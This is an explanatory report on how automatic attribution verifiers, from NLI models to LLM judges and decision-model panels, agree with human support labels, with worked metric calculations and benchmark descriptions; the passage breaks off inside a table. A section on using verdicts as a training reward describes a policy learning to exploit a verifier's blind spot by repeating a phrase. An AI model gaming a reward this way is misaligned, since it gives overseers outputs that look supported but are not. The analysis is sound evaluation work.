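# Accuracy of automatic attribution verifiers against human judgments

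## What a verifier decides and how its errors are counted

An attribution verifier is a program that takes a claim and a source text and classifies the claim as supported or unsupported by the source. Suppose the claim is that George Harrison was 25 when his album "Wonderwall Music" came out, and the source is an encyclopedia passage that gives his date of birth as 25 February 1943 and the album's release date as November 1968. The correct verdict is "supported", although the passage doesn't state Harrison's age and a reader has to work it out from the two dates.

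Such programs matter because chatbots and search engines now cite sources for their answers, often poorly. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, audited four commercial systems in early 2023 and found that citations fully supported only 51.5% of the generated sentences. Human annotators did that checking, and Yue, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Evaluation of Attribution by Large Language Models*, put its cost at about one dollar per example. Programs are far cheaper. *MiniCheck* (2024), which presents a small verifier of the same name, reports that running GPT-4 over some 13,000 claims cost $107, less than a cent each. Developers can use the verdicts to compare systems, to filter answers before anyone reads them, or as a training signal. Whether they should depends on how often, and in which cases, the verdicts agree with those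 of careful human readers.

### Support and truth

The usual definition of support is "Attributable to Identified Sources" (AIS), from *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2023). A claim s, which must make sense on its own once the time of speaking is known, is attributable to a source passage P if a generic hearer would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, "According to P, s". Annotators using AIS mark a response as not fully attributable if the document lacks any part of it, if its wording is misleading, or if it changes even a small detail.

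The standard permits inference, including arithmetic. Rashkin and colleagues give the example of a source that lists the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and a claim that "The Lord of the Rings" trilogy runs for 558 minutes. Besides adding the times, the hearer has to know that these three films make up the trilogy and assume that the claim concerns the theatrical editions. People differ in how much they will infer, so human labels disagree to some extent even when everybody follows the instructions.

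Many claims cannot be understood without context. To interpret "He was 25 years old", a reader needs to know from the preceding conversation who "he" is and what time is meant. The AIS procedure therefore has two steps. Annotators first see the output and its context without the source, and decide whether they can understand the output. If� they can, they then see the source and judge whether it supports the output. The source is withheld at first because seeing it would help annotators fill in a vague sentence's missing details without noticing.

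Whether a source supports a claim is separate from whether the claim is true. A web page that misdates Harrison's album to July 2006 supports the false claim that the album came out then. A true claim can also lack support. The encyclopedia passage doesn't support the sentence "It was the first solo album by a member of the Beatles", even if the sentence is true, because the passage identifies Harrison as the band's lead guitarist and the album as his own debut but contains nothing about the other three members. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately leave out factuality because establishing it would require a measure of source quality alongside AIS. A verifier that made no errors could therefore still approve many false claims if the sources were bad.

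### Three labels, two verdicts

Human annotators often work with more than two labels. Liu and colleagues asked annotators to judge whether each citation gives full, partial or no support. A citation gives full support if it supports all of the information in the statement, partial support if it supports only some of it, and no support if it supports none of it, either because the page is irrelevant or because it contradicts the statement. Their example of partial support is a sentence that credits cycling with improved cardiovascular health and lowered cholesterol, citing two pages that each support only one of those benefits.

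Comparing such labels with a two-way verdict requires deciding whether partial support counts as unsupported (a strict cut) or supported (a lenient cut). AIS implies the strict cut, and the large pooled benchmarks use it. *AttributionBench* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2024) merges seven datasets and converts labels such as "partially support" to "not attributable". *MiniCheck* does the same with the graded labels in LLM-AggreFact, its own collection of ten datasets.

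The practice varies, however, even within a single study. Liu and colleagues use a binary judgment for citation recall, the share of statements that their citations fully support. For citation precision, the share of citations that support their statement, they count a partially supporting citation as correct if the citations together fully support the statement and none does so alone. Both cycling pages would therefore count as correct. Yue and colleagues divide failures by kind instead of degree. They label a claim attributable, extrapolatory (the source lacks the information to back it) or contradictory. In their example of a contradiction, a generated answer puts German unemployment in 2020 at 4.31% and cites a page that gives 3.81%. Their scheme has no label for partial support, but it is simple to reduce to two classes, since everything except "attributable" becomes unsupported.

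The choice of cut can greatly change the size of the supported class. *WiCE* (Kamoi, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) pairs Wikipedia sentences with the web pages they cite. In its development set, 33.0% of the claims are supported, 54.7% partially supported and 12.3% not supported, so the supported class is 33% of the data under a strict cut and about 88% under a lenient one that includes partial support. The unit of judgment has a similar effect. When Kamoi and colleagues split each sentence into its component facts, the fully supported share rose to 55.8%, because a component that lacked full support no longer lowered the label of the whole sentence. These shares do not describe Wikipedia in general, since the dataset leaves out claims that a weaker model could easily confirm.

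The choice of cut also changes how closely a program seems to agree with people. In *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) had human judges and OpenAI's GPT-4o label the same 6,742 pairs of answer sentence and cited passage at the Text Retrieval Conference. If only full support counts as supported, the humans found support in 41% of the pairs and GPT-4o in 46%, a gap of five points. If partial support counts too, the figures are 65% and 82%, a gap of 17 points. To score whole answers, Thakur and colleagues use weights instead of a cut: 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for no support. This keeps the middle label but counts every partially supported sentence as exactly half.

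### A worked table of 200 claims

Most verifiers produce a score, typically between 0 and 1, and need a threshold to turn it into a two-way decision. The counts below are invented so readers can check each measure by hand. The verifier accepts a claim as supported if the score is at least 0.5, and the last three columns give the human label.

| Verifier's score | Verdict | Full support | Partial support | No support |
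|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 or more | accepted | 96 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.5 to below 0.9 | accepted | 40 | 6 | 2 |
| below 0.5 | rejected | 24 | 17 | 13 |
| Total | | 160 | 25 | 15 |

Under the strict cut there are 160 supported and 40 unsupported claims. With "supported" as the positive class, the verdicts fall into four cells, which together form the confusion matrix:

- true positives (TP), supported claims that the verifier accepts: 96 + 40 = 136
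- false negatives (FN), supported claims that it rejects: 24
- false positives (FP), unsupported claims that it accepts: 2 + 6 + 2 = 10
- true negatives (TN), unsupported claims that it rejects: 17 + 13 = 30

These four counts are enough to calculate all the usual measures except ROC AUC, which also requires the scores. The last column repeats the calculation with the lenient cut, which moves the 25 partially supported claims to the positive class. The counts then become TP = 144, FN = 41, FP = 2 and TN = 13.

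| Measure | Formula | Strict cut | Lenient cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| True-positive rate (TPR) | TP / (TP + FN) | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| False-positive rate (FPR) | FP / (FP + TN) | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| True-negative rate (TNR) | TN / (FP + TN) = 1 − FPR | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Balanced accuracy | (TPR + TNR) / 2 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Macro-F1 | average of 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) and 2TN / (2TN + FP + FN) | 0.76 | 0.62 |
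| ROC AUC | chance that a supported claim outscores an unsupported one, ties counting half | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Cohen's kappa | (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) | 0.53 | 0.29 |

The verdicts are the same in both columns, and only the labels of 25 claims differ. Relabeling those claims raises balanced accuracy slightly but cuts kappa by almost half. A reader who compares two papers without checking how each one labeled partial support may therefore be comparing labeling policies rather than verifier accuracy.

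The measures differ mainly in how they handle unequal classes. Plain accuracy, the share of verdicts that match the label, handles them poorly. On the WiCE development set, a program that accepted every claim would be right 33% of the time under the strict cut and 88% under the lenient one. Its balanced accuracy would be 50% in both cases, since its TPR is 1 and its TNR is 0. *MiniCheck* reports balanced accuracy because the share of unsupported claims varies widely among its test sets.

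Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the two classes. In the worked table, under the strict cut, F1 is 0.89 for the supported class and 0.64 for the much smaller unsupported class. Unlike balanced accuracy, macro-F1 changes with the class mix even when the verifier stays the same. With the same TPR of 0.85 and FPR of 0.25, a verifier would score 0.80 on 100 supported and 100 unsupported claims. Li and colleagues use macro-F1 on test sets with equal classes, so differences in class mix do not affect their comparisons.

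Cohen's kappa adjusts observed agreement for the agreement two raters would reach by chance, given how often each uses each label. In the table, humans label 80% of the claims "supported" and the verifier accepts 73%, so chance agreement is 0.80 × 0.73 + 0.20 × 0.27 = 0.638. Observed agreement is 166 out of 200, or 0.83. Kappa is then (0.83 − 0.638) / (1 − 0.638) = 0.53. Researchers also use kappa for pairs of human annotators, which makes it convenient for checking whether a program agrees with a person about as well as another person does. Kappa also depends on the class mix, and the same verifier would have a kappa of 0.60 if the classes were equal in size.

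ROC AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is computed from scores without choosing a threshold. The curve plots TPR against FPR as the threshold varies. In the worked table, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 would lower the FPR from 0.25 to 0.05 and the TPR from 0.85 to 0.60. The area under the curve equals the probability that a randomly drawn supported claim scores higher than a randomly drawn unsupported one, with ties counted as half. The table contains 160 × 40 = 6,400 such pairs. The supported claim is in a higher score band in 4,848 of them and in the same band in 1,232, so the AUC is (4,848 + 616) / 6,400 = 0.85.

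A verifier with a good AUC can still give poor verdicts, because in use it has to apply a particular threshold. *MiniCheck* uses the midpoint of the score range for every dataset, on the ground that a verifier should work on new material without tuning. Some systems do much worse at the midpoint than with tuned thresholds. SummaC-CV, an older verifier built on a model of textual entailment, has an average balanced accuracy of 71.3% with thresholds tuned to each dataset and 62.1% at the midpoint. Changing a language model's prompt can act much like moving a threshold. When Li and colleagues reworded the instructions to GPT-3.5, overall performance hardly improved, and the change mainly exchanged false positives for false negatives.

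AUC is unaffected by the ratio of supported to unsupported claims, but it is higher when more of the unsupported claims cite irrelevant sources rather than partly supporting ones. Zhang, Aliannejadi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Fine-Grained Citation Evaluation in Generated Text*, measured AUC separately for each pair of support levels, using the citations that Liu and colleagues had labelled. AutoAIS, an entailment model with 11 billion parameters, reached 92.6% on full against no support, 82.3% on full against partial support and 73.9% on partial against no support. Under a strict cut, which counts partial support as unsupported, the overall AUC is an average of the first two figures, weighted by the share of each type among the unsupported claims. Partial support accounts for 24% of the unsupported pairs in Liu and colleagues' data, which would put the strict AUC at about 90%. In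 WiCE it accounts for 82%, which would lower the AUC to about 84% if the pairwise figures stayed the same.

Papers differ in how they count and define false positives, which can mislead readers. Li and colleagues give false positives as a percentage of all claims, whereas the FPR is a percentage of unsupported claims only. The 10 false positives in the worked table are 5% of all claims but 25% of unsupported claims. On test sets with equal numbers of supported and unsupported claims, the figure Li and colleagues give has to be doubled to get the FPR. The introduction to *MiniCheck* calls for a low false positive rate because "most generated statements are correct". That reason makes sense only if a "positive" is a detected error, so that a false positive is a false alarm about a good claim. In this report, a false positive is always an unsupported claim that the verifier accepts.

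### The base rate

TPR and FPR describe a verifier's behavior on claims whose status is already known. Somebody who relies on the verdicts has a different question: of the claims that the verifier accepted, how many are unsupported? The answer depends on the base rate, the share b of all claims that are supported:

unsupported share of accepted claims = (1 − b) × FPR / [b × TPR + (1 − b) × FPR]

For the same verifier, with TPR = 0.85 and FPR = 0.25, the share of accepted claims that are unsupported depends on how many of the claims it checks are supported. If 90% are supported, then out of every 1,000 claims the verifier accepts 765 supported and 25 unsupported ones, so about 3% of the accepted claims are unsupported. If only half are supported, it accepts 425 supported and 125 unsupported ones, and the share rises to about 23%.

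Both situations occur in practice. The 51.5% that Liu and colleagues measured is close to the even split. In the *MiniCheck* test sets, the share of unsupported claims ranges from 10% in a set of news summaries to 77% in a set of reasoning steps checked against Wikipedia. At 77%, half of the claims that the verifier above accepted would be unsupported.

A high base rate instead makes the verifier's rejections less reliable. When 90% of claims are supported, the verifier rejects 135 supported claims and only 75 unsupported ones per 1,000. Nearly two thirds of its rejections are therefore mistakes, so using it as a filter would mostly remove supported claims.

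### A verdict as a reward

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained (the policy) produces a text, receives a number called the reward, and shifts towards texts with higher rewards. A verifier's verdicts can serve as the reward, for example 1 for each claim it accepts and 0 for each claim it rejects. At the rates used above, a supported claim then receives 0.85 on average and an unsupported one 0.25. The difference of 0.60, known as Youden's J, is the average incentive to stay with the sources. A benchmark score is an average over claims collected beforehand, which the verdicts do not influence, so the verifier only has to be right often enough over that fixed mix. In training, the policy writes the claims, and it writes more of whatever the verifier accepted before, so the verifier's mistakes must also have no pattern that the policy can learn. Suppose that the two unsupported claims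 with scores of 0.9 or more in the worked table share a turn of phrase, and that the verifier accepts any unsupported claim phrased that way. On the benchmark, this flaw accounts for 2 of the 40 unsupported claims, or five points of FPR. If the policy learns to use the phrase in every claim, the FPR rises to 100%.

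## How NLI models, AlignScore, MiniCheck and LLM judges reach a verdict

A verifier's design largely determines whether its mistakes form a pattern that a policy could learn, especially how much of the source it reads at once and what examples it was trained on. An example from *MiniCheck* shows the differences. The source is an interview about airlines. One speaker, Lin, predicts that some airlines will blame factors outside their control, such as weather and labor problems. The other, Trippler, replies that those factors are within the airlines' control, but then excuses them for the weather and criticizes them only over labor. The claim is that some airlines say weather and labor problems are beyond their control, "but experts disagree".

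This sentence contains four atomic facts (the smallest statements that a reader can check separately): airlines make the excuse about weather, they make it about labor, experts reject it for weather, and experts reject it for labor. The third fact lacks support, because Trippler accepts the excuse about weather. Under the strict cut, the right verdict is "unsupported", even though the other three facts hold. To reach that verdict, a verifier has to check the weather part separately and read Trippler's first remark together with the concession that follows it.

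### NLI models

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one text, the premise, entails another, the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). To use an NLI model as a verifier, a developer enters the source as the premise and the claim as the hypothesis, and uses the probability of entailment as the score. *TRUE* (Honovich, Aharoni and colleagues, 2022) did this with T5-11B, a language model with 11 billion parameters, after fine-tuning it on Adversarial NLI (ANLI), a dataset whose human writers tried to fool existing models.

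The model Google later released, *t5_xxl_true_nli_mixture*, differs slightly from the one in the paper. According to a copy of its description, Hugging Face's *t5 xxl true nli mixture 2*, the developers trained it similarly but replaced ANLI with other datasets. Another copy, tdolega's *t5_xxl_true_nli_mixture-bf16*, lists six datasets: VitaminC, MNLI, SNLI, FEVER, PAWS and SciTail. VitaminC, FEVER and PAWS also supply three of the eleven datasets in the TRUE benchmark, so the released model has an advantage there that it would not have on new material.

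For the airline claim, the input is "premise:" followed by the interview, then "hypothesis:" followed by the claim. The model outputs 1 for entailment or 0 for anything else, and the probability of a 1 can serve as a graded score. Because this single number covers all four facts, the model is likely to be too lenient when most of a claim holds and a small part fails. It is also likely to be weaker on long sources, since it learned mostly from short ones. In the versions that Honovich and colleagues measured, the median evidence text is 21 tokens long in PAWS, 26 in VitaminC and 44 in FEVER, compared with 550 for the news articles in one of their summarization sets.

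*SummaC* (2021) splits the source and the summary into sentences because NLI models work best on single sentences. It then scores every pair, with the source sentence as the premise and the summary sentence as the hypothesis, so checking a 5-sentence summary against a 40-sentence source takes 200 model calls. The simpler version, SummaC-ZS, takes the highest entailment score for each summary sentence and averages them. SummaC-Conv, which other papers also call SummaC-CV, instead trains a small neural network to combine the scores.

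SummaC would probably reject the airline claim, but only because no single sentence of the interview covers both the airlines' excuse and the expert's reply, so no pair should score highly. It would do the same if Trippler had dismissed both excuses and the claim were fully supported. Pair scoring is therefore likely to reject supported claims whose evidence spans several sentences, such as the claim about George Harrison's age if the two dates were in separate sentences.

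Averaging creates the opposite risk in longer texts. If four sentences score 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.05, their average is 0.73, so the text passes a threshold of 0.5 despite its unsupported sentence. Honovich and colleagues suggest taking the minimum instead, which would be 0.05 here, but warn that this would reject more supported texts.

Ordinary NLI models can also be too strict. *With a Little Push, NLI Models can Robustly and Efficiently Predict Faithfulness* (Steen, Opitz and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a chatbot that says it loves American pancakes and that they are like Scotch pancakes. The source confirms only the comparison, so it does not strictly entail the whole reply, but human annotators ignored the remark about love and labelled the reply faithful. Steen and colleagues added similar harmless phrases to training examples without changing the labels, to teach the model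 to ignore them.

They also subtracted the probability of contradiction from that of entailment, because nearly all the texts their model classed as contradictory were unfaithful, while it classed almost all the faithful texts with low entailment scores as neutral. In addition, they ran the model 15 times with different random parts of the network switched off and averaged the results. Together, these two changes let a 350-million-parameter model slightly outperform the 11-billion-parameter one on TRUE. The subtraction probably helps less with citations, because a claim the source doesn't address counts as unsupported even though nothing contradicts it, and *MiniCheck* reports that contradictions are rare in its benchmark.

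### AlignScore

AlignScore (Zha et al., 2023) keeps the structure of an NLI model but is trained on a much wider range of data. *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (2024) lists seven tasks in that data: NLI, question answering, fact verification, paraphrase, semantic similarity, information retrieval and summarization. Each example is converted into a context, a claim and a label. Depending on the task, the label is yes or no, one of "aligned", "contradict" and "neutral", or a number from 0 to 1. The training set has about 4.7 million examples, and the model has 355 million parameters.

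Converting a task can require rewriting its text. *Text Alignment Is An Efficient Unified Model for Massive NLP Tasks* (2023) applies the same kind of function to a wider range of tasks, including ones in which a program has to work out whom a pronoun refers to. To convert these, the paper replaces the pronoun with the correct name and labels the resulting text as aligned with the original.

The underlying language model, RoBERTa, can read only 512 tokens at a time, so AlignScore divides long sources:

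1. It splits the source into chunks of roughly 350 tokens, or about 260 English words.
2. It splits the claim into sentences.
3. It scores each claim sentence against each chunk.
4. It keeps the highest score for each sentence.
5. It averages those scores over the sentences.

*Adapting AlignScore Mertic for Factual Consistency Evaluation of Text in Russian* (2025) reuses this procedure with overlapping chunks that end at sentence boundaries. The overlap makes a boundary less likely to separate two sentences that belong together.

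The airline claim is a single sentence, so its score is that of the best chunk. If the whole exchange fits into one chunk, that chunk contains all the relevant evidence. If a boundary falls just before Trippler excuses the weather, the first chunk contains the airlines' excuses and an unqualified statement that those factors are within their control. The claim looks well supported there, and because the rule keeps only the highest score, the concession in the next chunk cannot lower it. Chunking may thus produce false positives when a source makes a statement and qualifies it later, and false negatives when the evidence for one sentence is split across two chunks.

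Taking a maximum also gives an unsupported claim more chances to pass as the source gets longer. If each irrelevant chunk independently had a 2% chance of wrongly scoring above the threshold, the claim would have a 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%, chance of passing with a ten-chunk source. Errors on neighboring chunks are unlikely to be independent, which would reduce this figure.

AlignScore may also give overly high scores to claims that share a topic and vocabulary with the source but go slightly beyond it. Its training mix includes retrieval and similarity data, in which two texts can count as a match because they are about the same thing, even if one doesn't support the other.

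*Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) addresses the problem of the ignored qualification with a newer NLI-based design. It divides the source five times, into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 parts, which gives up to 31 overlapping chunks. For each claim, it takes the highest entailment score from any chunk and subtracts the highest contradiction score from any chunk, so Trippler's concession could count against the airline claim wherever it appeared in the source. The method combines the claims' scores with a geometric mean, which a single low value pulls down much further than an ordinary average. The geometric mean of the four scores of 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.05 would be 0.46, below a threshold of 0.5.

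### MiniCheck

*MiniCheck* attributes the weakness of earlier verifiers to their training data, which seldom required checking several facts against several sentences. Human-labelled examples of that kind are expensive, so *MiniCheck* uses two methods to generate them with language models.

The claim-to-document method starts from a claim that a person wrote:

1. GPT-3.5 splits the claim into atomic facts.
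2. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only in combination. A date of birth and a release date would do this for Harrison's age.
3. GPT-4 writes a document that conveys all of these sentences in its own words, without stating the conclusions. This document supports the claim.
4. GPT-4 writes another document with one of the sentences left out. A further check by GPT-4 tests whether the fact still follows from the other sentence of its pair and the remaining facts. If it doesn't, the new document becomes an unsupporting source for the claim.
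5. The developers merge the facts into every possible smaller claim and pair these with the documents.

The last step creates more training examples by combining the facts in each claim. A claim with four facts, like the one about airlines, yields 2⁴ − 1 = 15 combinations. If a document lacks the evidence for one fact, it fails to support the 8 combinations that include that fact but still supports the other 7. The same claim therefore appears in the data with both labels, depending only on whether the document contains the necessary evidence.

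The document-to-claim method starts from a real document, so that the sources resemble those a verifier is used on in practice. The developers cut the document into three chunks and have GPT-4 summarize each in one sentence. They assume these summaries are correct and split them into facts as before. Then they delete the sentences of each chunk one at a time, and after each deletion they use an entailment check to determine which facts are still supported. A combination of facts counts as supported only if every fact in it is supported. Finally, they test each summary against the other two chunks, which may repeat the same information in different words.

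The two methods produced 14,000 examples. The developers added 21,000 from ANLI, choosing cases that earlier models had misclassified and relabelling both "neutral" and "contradiction" as unsupported. The main MiniCheck model is Flan-T5-Large, with 770 million parameters, fine-tuned on these 35,000 examples. The same base model fine-tuned on all 163,000 ANLI examples had a balanced accuracy 13 points lower on the LLM-AggreFact benchmark, despite the larger training set.

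A later version has 7 billion parameters. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes it as InternLM 2.5 fine-tuned on 14,000 examples from ANLI and 21,000 synthetic examples written by Llama 3.1 405B. The total of 35,000 is the same as for the smaller model, but the split is reversed, which may be a mistake.

Given the interview and the airline claim, MiniCheck returns one score and accepts the claim if the score exceeds 0.5. Its synthetic training data should have prepared it for this case, which requires combining sentences and rejecting a claim for one missing fact. Both methods of generating that data create unsupported claims by removing evidence or moving to another part of the document, but neither alters a number or changes "may" to "will". MiniCheck may therefore be better at detecting missing evidence than slight distortions of evidence in the source, which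 it can learn to detect only from the ANLI examples. Another possible limitation is that the synthetic documents average fewer than 200 words.

MiniCheck can also reject a claim that its sources support only in combination, because it scores the claim against each document separately and accepts it only if at least one document supports the whole claim. The sentence about cycling would fail this test, since its two cited pages each support one health benefit. Joining the pages into one document before the check would avoid the problem.

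#### Splitting claims into atomic facts

Verifiers might avoid mistakes about small parts of a claim, as in the airline example, by checking each atomic fact separately and accepting the claim only if all of them pass. *MiniCheck* tested this on nine of its ten datasets, leaving out the one whose claims are already atomic, and found little benefit. Balanced accuracy rose by 0.3 points for GPT-4, 1.1 for AlignScore and 1.2 for SummaC-ZS, but fell by 1.4 for the 770-million-parameter MiniCheck and 3.3 for SummaC-CV. Claims typically contained two to four facts, so this method needed two to four times as many checks.

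Accumulating errors may be part of the reason. Suppose a verifier judges each fact independently, accepting 95% of supported facts and 25% of unsupported ones. It would accept a claim with three supported facts and one unsupported fact only 21% of the time (0.95³ × 0.25), but it would also accept a claim with four supported facts only 81% of the time (0.95⁴). Splitting makes the verifier stricter, so it can reject more supported claims as well as more unsupported ones. Even so, splitting shows which part of a claim failed, which a single score cannot do.

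Rewriting claims so that they make sense on their own did not improve any verifier in the comparison either, although GPT-4 changed between 11% and 57% of the claims in the seven datasets where context matters. *MiniCheck* suggests that models can often guess the missing context from the source.

### Small verifiers after MiniCheck

Seo and colleagues found that the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck did well on most material but poorly on claims that require several steps of reasoning, so they built ClearCheck to close that gap. Its synthetic data come from chains of Wikipedia articles. From an article on computers, for instance, a language model extracts the fact that computers can execute programs, generates a question about what a computer program is, and retrieves another article to answer it. After several rounds, the model writes a claim that depends on all the articles. To make unsupported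 versions, the developers remove some of the articles or change details in the claim. Changing details adds distortions, which MiniCheck's synthetic data lack.

Adding 25,200 of these examples to ANLI when training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model raised macro-F1 from 75.6 to 81.0 on Hover, a set of multi-step claims, and from 58.5 to 66.0 on CoverBench, which includes tables and other complex formats. It made little difference on ordinary claims.

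Two designs are smaller still. *ThinknCheck* (2026) trains a model with 1 billion parameters to write out its reasoning before the verdict. The training examples come from LLM-AggreFact's development set, excluding the roughly 21% on which GPT-4o-mini disagreed with the human label. If those were mainly hard claims and not labelling errors, the model has had little training on cases where people and language models differ. *Med-V1* (2026) specializes in biomedical claims. Fine-tuning raised the average accuracy of two models with 3 billion parameters from about 0.51 to 0.73, which suggests that small models gain a lot from training in a particular field.

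| Verifier | Parameters | Training examples | Where the examples come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummaC-ZS | 60 million | 371,000 | NLI data |
| Google's T5-XXL | 11 billion | 1.7 million | six datasets, including NLI and fact verification |
| AlignScore | 355 million | 4.7 million | seven language tasks |
| MiniCheck | 770 million | 35,000 | ANLI and GPT-written data |
| MiniCheck 7B | 7 billion | 35,000 | ANLI and Llama-written data |
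| ClearCheck | 8 billion | 82,000 | ANLI and multi-step claims |
| ThinknCheck | 1 billion | 24,100 | benchmark claims with written reasoning |

### LLM judges

An LLM judge needs no special training. A developer gives a general language model the source, the claim and instructions, and reads the verdict from its answer. The instructions tell the model what counts as support, which other verifiers learn from training data. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) instructs OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to reject a claim if any materially important part is missing, contradicted, wrong about a number or date, too broad in scope or embellished. A judge that followed these instructions would reject the airline claim, because "experts disagree" is broader than what Trippler said.

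Some LLM judges return no score. For example, the provider of GPT-6 Astra does not release the model's token probabilities, so a developer has no threshold to adjust and can make the judge stricter or more lenient only by changing the prompt.

With the basic prompt from Li and colleagues, GPT-3.5 made mainly false positives, and three stricter versions mostly replaced these with false negatives. The first included an instruction to break the claim down and verify it step by step, the second added one to be strict about every factual detail, and the third added one to make any inference or summary needed to understand the texts. Adding the user's question to the prompt did not help either, because the model sometimes rejected a supported claim for failing to answer the question.

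Reasoning before the verdict had more varied effects in the same study. On ExpertQA, a set of specialist questions, it lowered GPT-4's FPR from 66% to 53% but also lowered its TPR from 84% to 72%, so Youden's J rose only from 0.18 to 0.20. On LFQA, a set of long answers, the FPR fell from 46% to 30% while the TPR barely changed. J rose from 0.45 to 0.61, so reasoning evidently did more than shift the threshold on this set.

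Later results give less reason to expect a large gain from reasoning. Seo and colleagues trained ClearCheck to answer either directly or after reasoning, and the two modes scored the same. When Do Rosario and Atef raised GPT-6 Astra's reasoning effort from low to high, balanced accuracy on 495 claims changed by 0.3 points. That was a weak test because their prompt told the model not to write out any reasoning, and even at high effort it typically used only 21 hidden reasoning tokens.

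Worked examples have helped more consistently than instructions. Seo and colleagues gave 12 language models the same nine examples, three each of attributable, not attributable and contradictory claims, with reasoning for each. All but one of the models scored higher than with instructions alone (zero-shot). OpenAI's o1 rose from 85.4 to 88.7 in macro-F1 and Llama 3.1 8B from 67.2 to 73.9. The choice of examples mattered little for GPT-4o, which scored between 86.4 and 87.4 with four other sets, compared with 83.3 without examples.

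The examples also made judges stricter about doubtful claims. Seo and colleagues had set aside 159 claims whose correct label was debatable. Where the doubt came from missing context, GPT-4o accepted 83% of the claims without examples and 67% with them. For claims that depended on outside knowledge, the share fell from 91% to 66%. The same model may therefore have quite different FPRs with different prompts.

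The most likely source of systematic error in a general-purpose LLM judge is its broad knowledge. It may have learned in training that "Wonderwall Music" was the first solo album by a Beatle, and mark that claim as supported although the cited passage doesn't establish it. If so, LLM judges should make more false positives on true but unsupported claims than on false ones. They may also fill gaps in a source with plausible inferences.

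### Decision models and panels

Decision models, a newer type of system, have the highest published scores on LLM-AggreFact as of November 2026. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reports that they hold the top five places on the benchmark's public leaderboard: Bespoke Labs' Nimble, Cloudflare's Clef, Perplexity's Decider, TypeSafe's Jev and Liquid AI's d1-ultra. A decision model takes a question with a fixed list of possible answers and returns one of them, with a probability for each, without writing any text. For the airline claim, the request would contain the interview, the claim and the options "supported" and "not supported". A developer can then set a threshold on the probability, as with an NLI model.

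Decision models are also cheap. Do Rosario and Atef, who work for the software company CustomGPT.ai, put the price of 1,000 verdicts at about 5 cents for Jev and $8.93 for GPT-6 Astra. They tried a cascade that accepts Jev's verdict when its probability is decisive and otherwise sends the claim to GPT-6 Astra. This cut the cost to $2.92 at about the same balanced accuracy. Sending the same share of claims to GPT-6 Astra at random worked equally well, so Jev's confidence was a poor guide to which of its verdicts were wrong. A cascade of this kind also leaves the cheaper model's confident errors uncorrected.

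Panels use several models to judge the same claim. In GauntletScore, which Hobbs and Hinson built at Genstrata, two decision models check every claim. A general-purpose language model also checks it unless the first two both find it supported with high confidence. The system breaks the claim into parts and asks the models a closed question about each part. It starts from even odds and multiplies them by each answer's likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable that answer is if the part is supported than if it isn't. Two answers with a ratio of 4 each would bring the odds to 16 to 1, a probability of 94%. The system caps the influence of any one answer and counts evidence against a claim only if two models agree on it.

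For the airline claim, the outcome would depend on how many readers detect that Trippler excuses the weather. If both decision models miss this and are confident, the claim never reaches the third reader. This shortcut settled 5,911 of the 29,320 test claims, and 74 of those verdicts were wrong. If only one reader detects the concession, its objection doesn't count under the two-reader rule. The panel is therefore expected to be weak on errors so subtle that only one reader catches them. In a sample of 2,992 claims, the panel accepted more supported claims than its strictest reader did alone but caught fewer unsupported ones, and the difference in balanced accuracy was too small to be conclusive.

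Combining verifiers helps most when they make different mistakes. Each of the two decision models in GauntletScore accepted about 89% of supported claims and rejected about 67% of unsupported ones. If three verifiers with these rates erred independently, a majority vote would accept 97% of supported claims and reject 75% of unsupported ones, for a balanced accuracy of about 86%. GauntletScore uses a different voting rule and a stricter third verifier, but its balanced accuracy of 79.5% is low enough to suggest that the verifiers often fail on the same claims or that some of the human labels are wrong.

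Shared mistakes matter even more when a panel of LLM judges supplies the labels. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) used a panel of six LLM judges to label citations in AI-written research reports, then compared eight judges on 624 claim-source pairs. The eight judges' scores on factual support were statistically indistinguishable. If any of the panel's errors remain in the labels, a judge that makes the same errors would score higher than it should.

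## Scores on TRUE, AttributionBench and LLM-AggreFact

Human labels avoid the circularity of letting LLM judges grade other LLM judges. Three large benchmarks pool such labels: TRUE, from 2022, and AttributionBench and LLM-AggreFact, both from 2024. Their sources overlap. BEGIN, a set of chatbot replies, is in both TRUE and AttributionBench. AttributionBench and LLM-AggreFact share ExpertQA, LFQA and the search-engine answers that Liu and colleagues audited. All five of TRUE's summarization sets come from studies that LLM-AggreFact also draws on. Similar results on two of these benchmarks are therefore weaker confirmation than similar results on unrelated datasets would be, since one unusual set of labels can affect both.

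### TRUE

Before 2022, researchers usually tested these tools by checking whether the verifiers' rankings of summarization systems matched people's. A verifier can pass that test and still misjudge many individual texts. *TRUE* instead tests verifiers' judgments of each text, using eleven datasets whose labels it reduces to two classes.

| Dataset | Type of text | Who labelled it | Examples | Supported |
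|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRANK | news summaries | three annotators per sentence, majority vote | 671 | 33% |
| SummEval | news summaries | three experts, who all had to give the top score | 1,600 | 82% |
| MNBM | news summaries | three annotators, majority vote | 2,500 | 10% |
| QAGS (two sets) | news summaries | three annotators per sentence, majority vote | 474 | 48% |
| BEGIN | chatbot replies | annotators, one sentence at a time | 836 | 34% |
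| Q² | chatbot replies | three of the dataset's authors, one per reply | 1,088 | 58% |
| DialFact | chatbot replies | annotators | 8,689 | 39% |
| FEVER | claims about Wikipedia | annotators | 18,209 | 35% |
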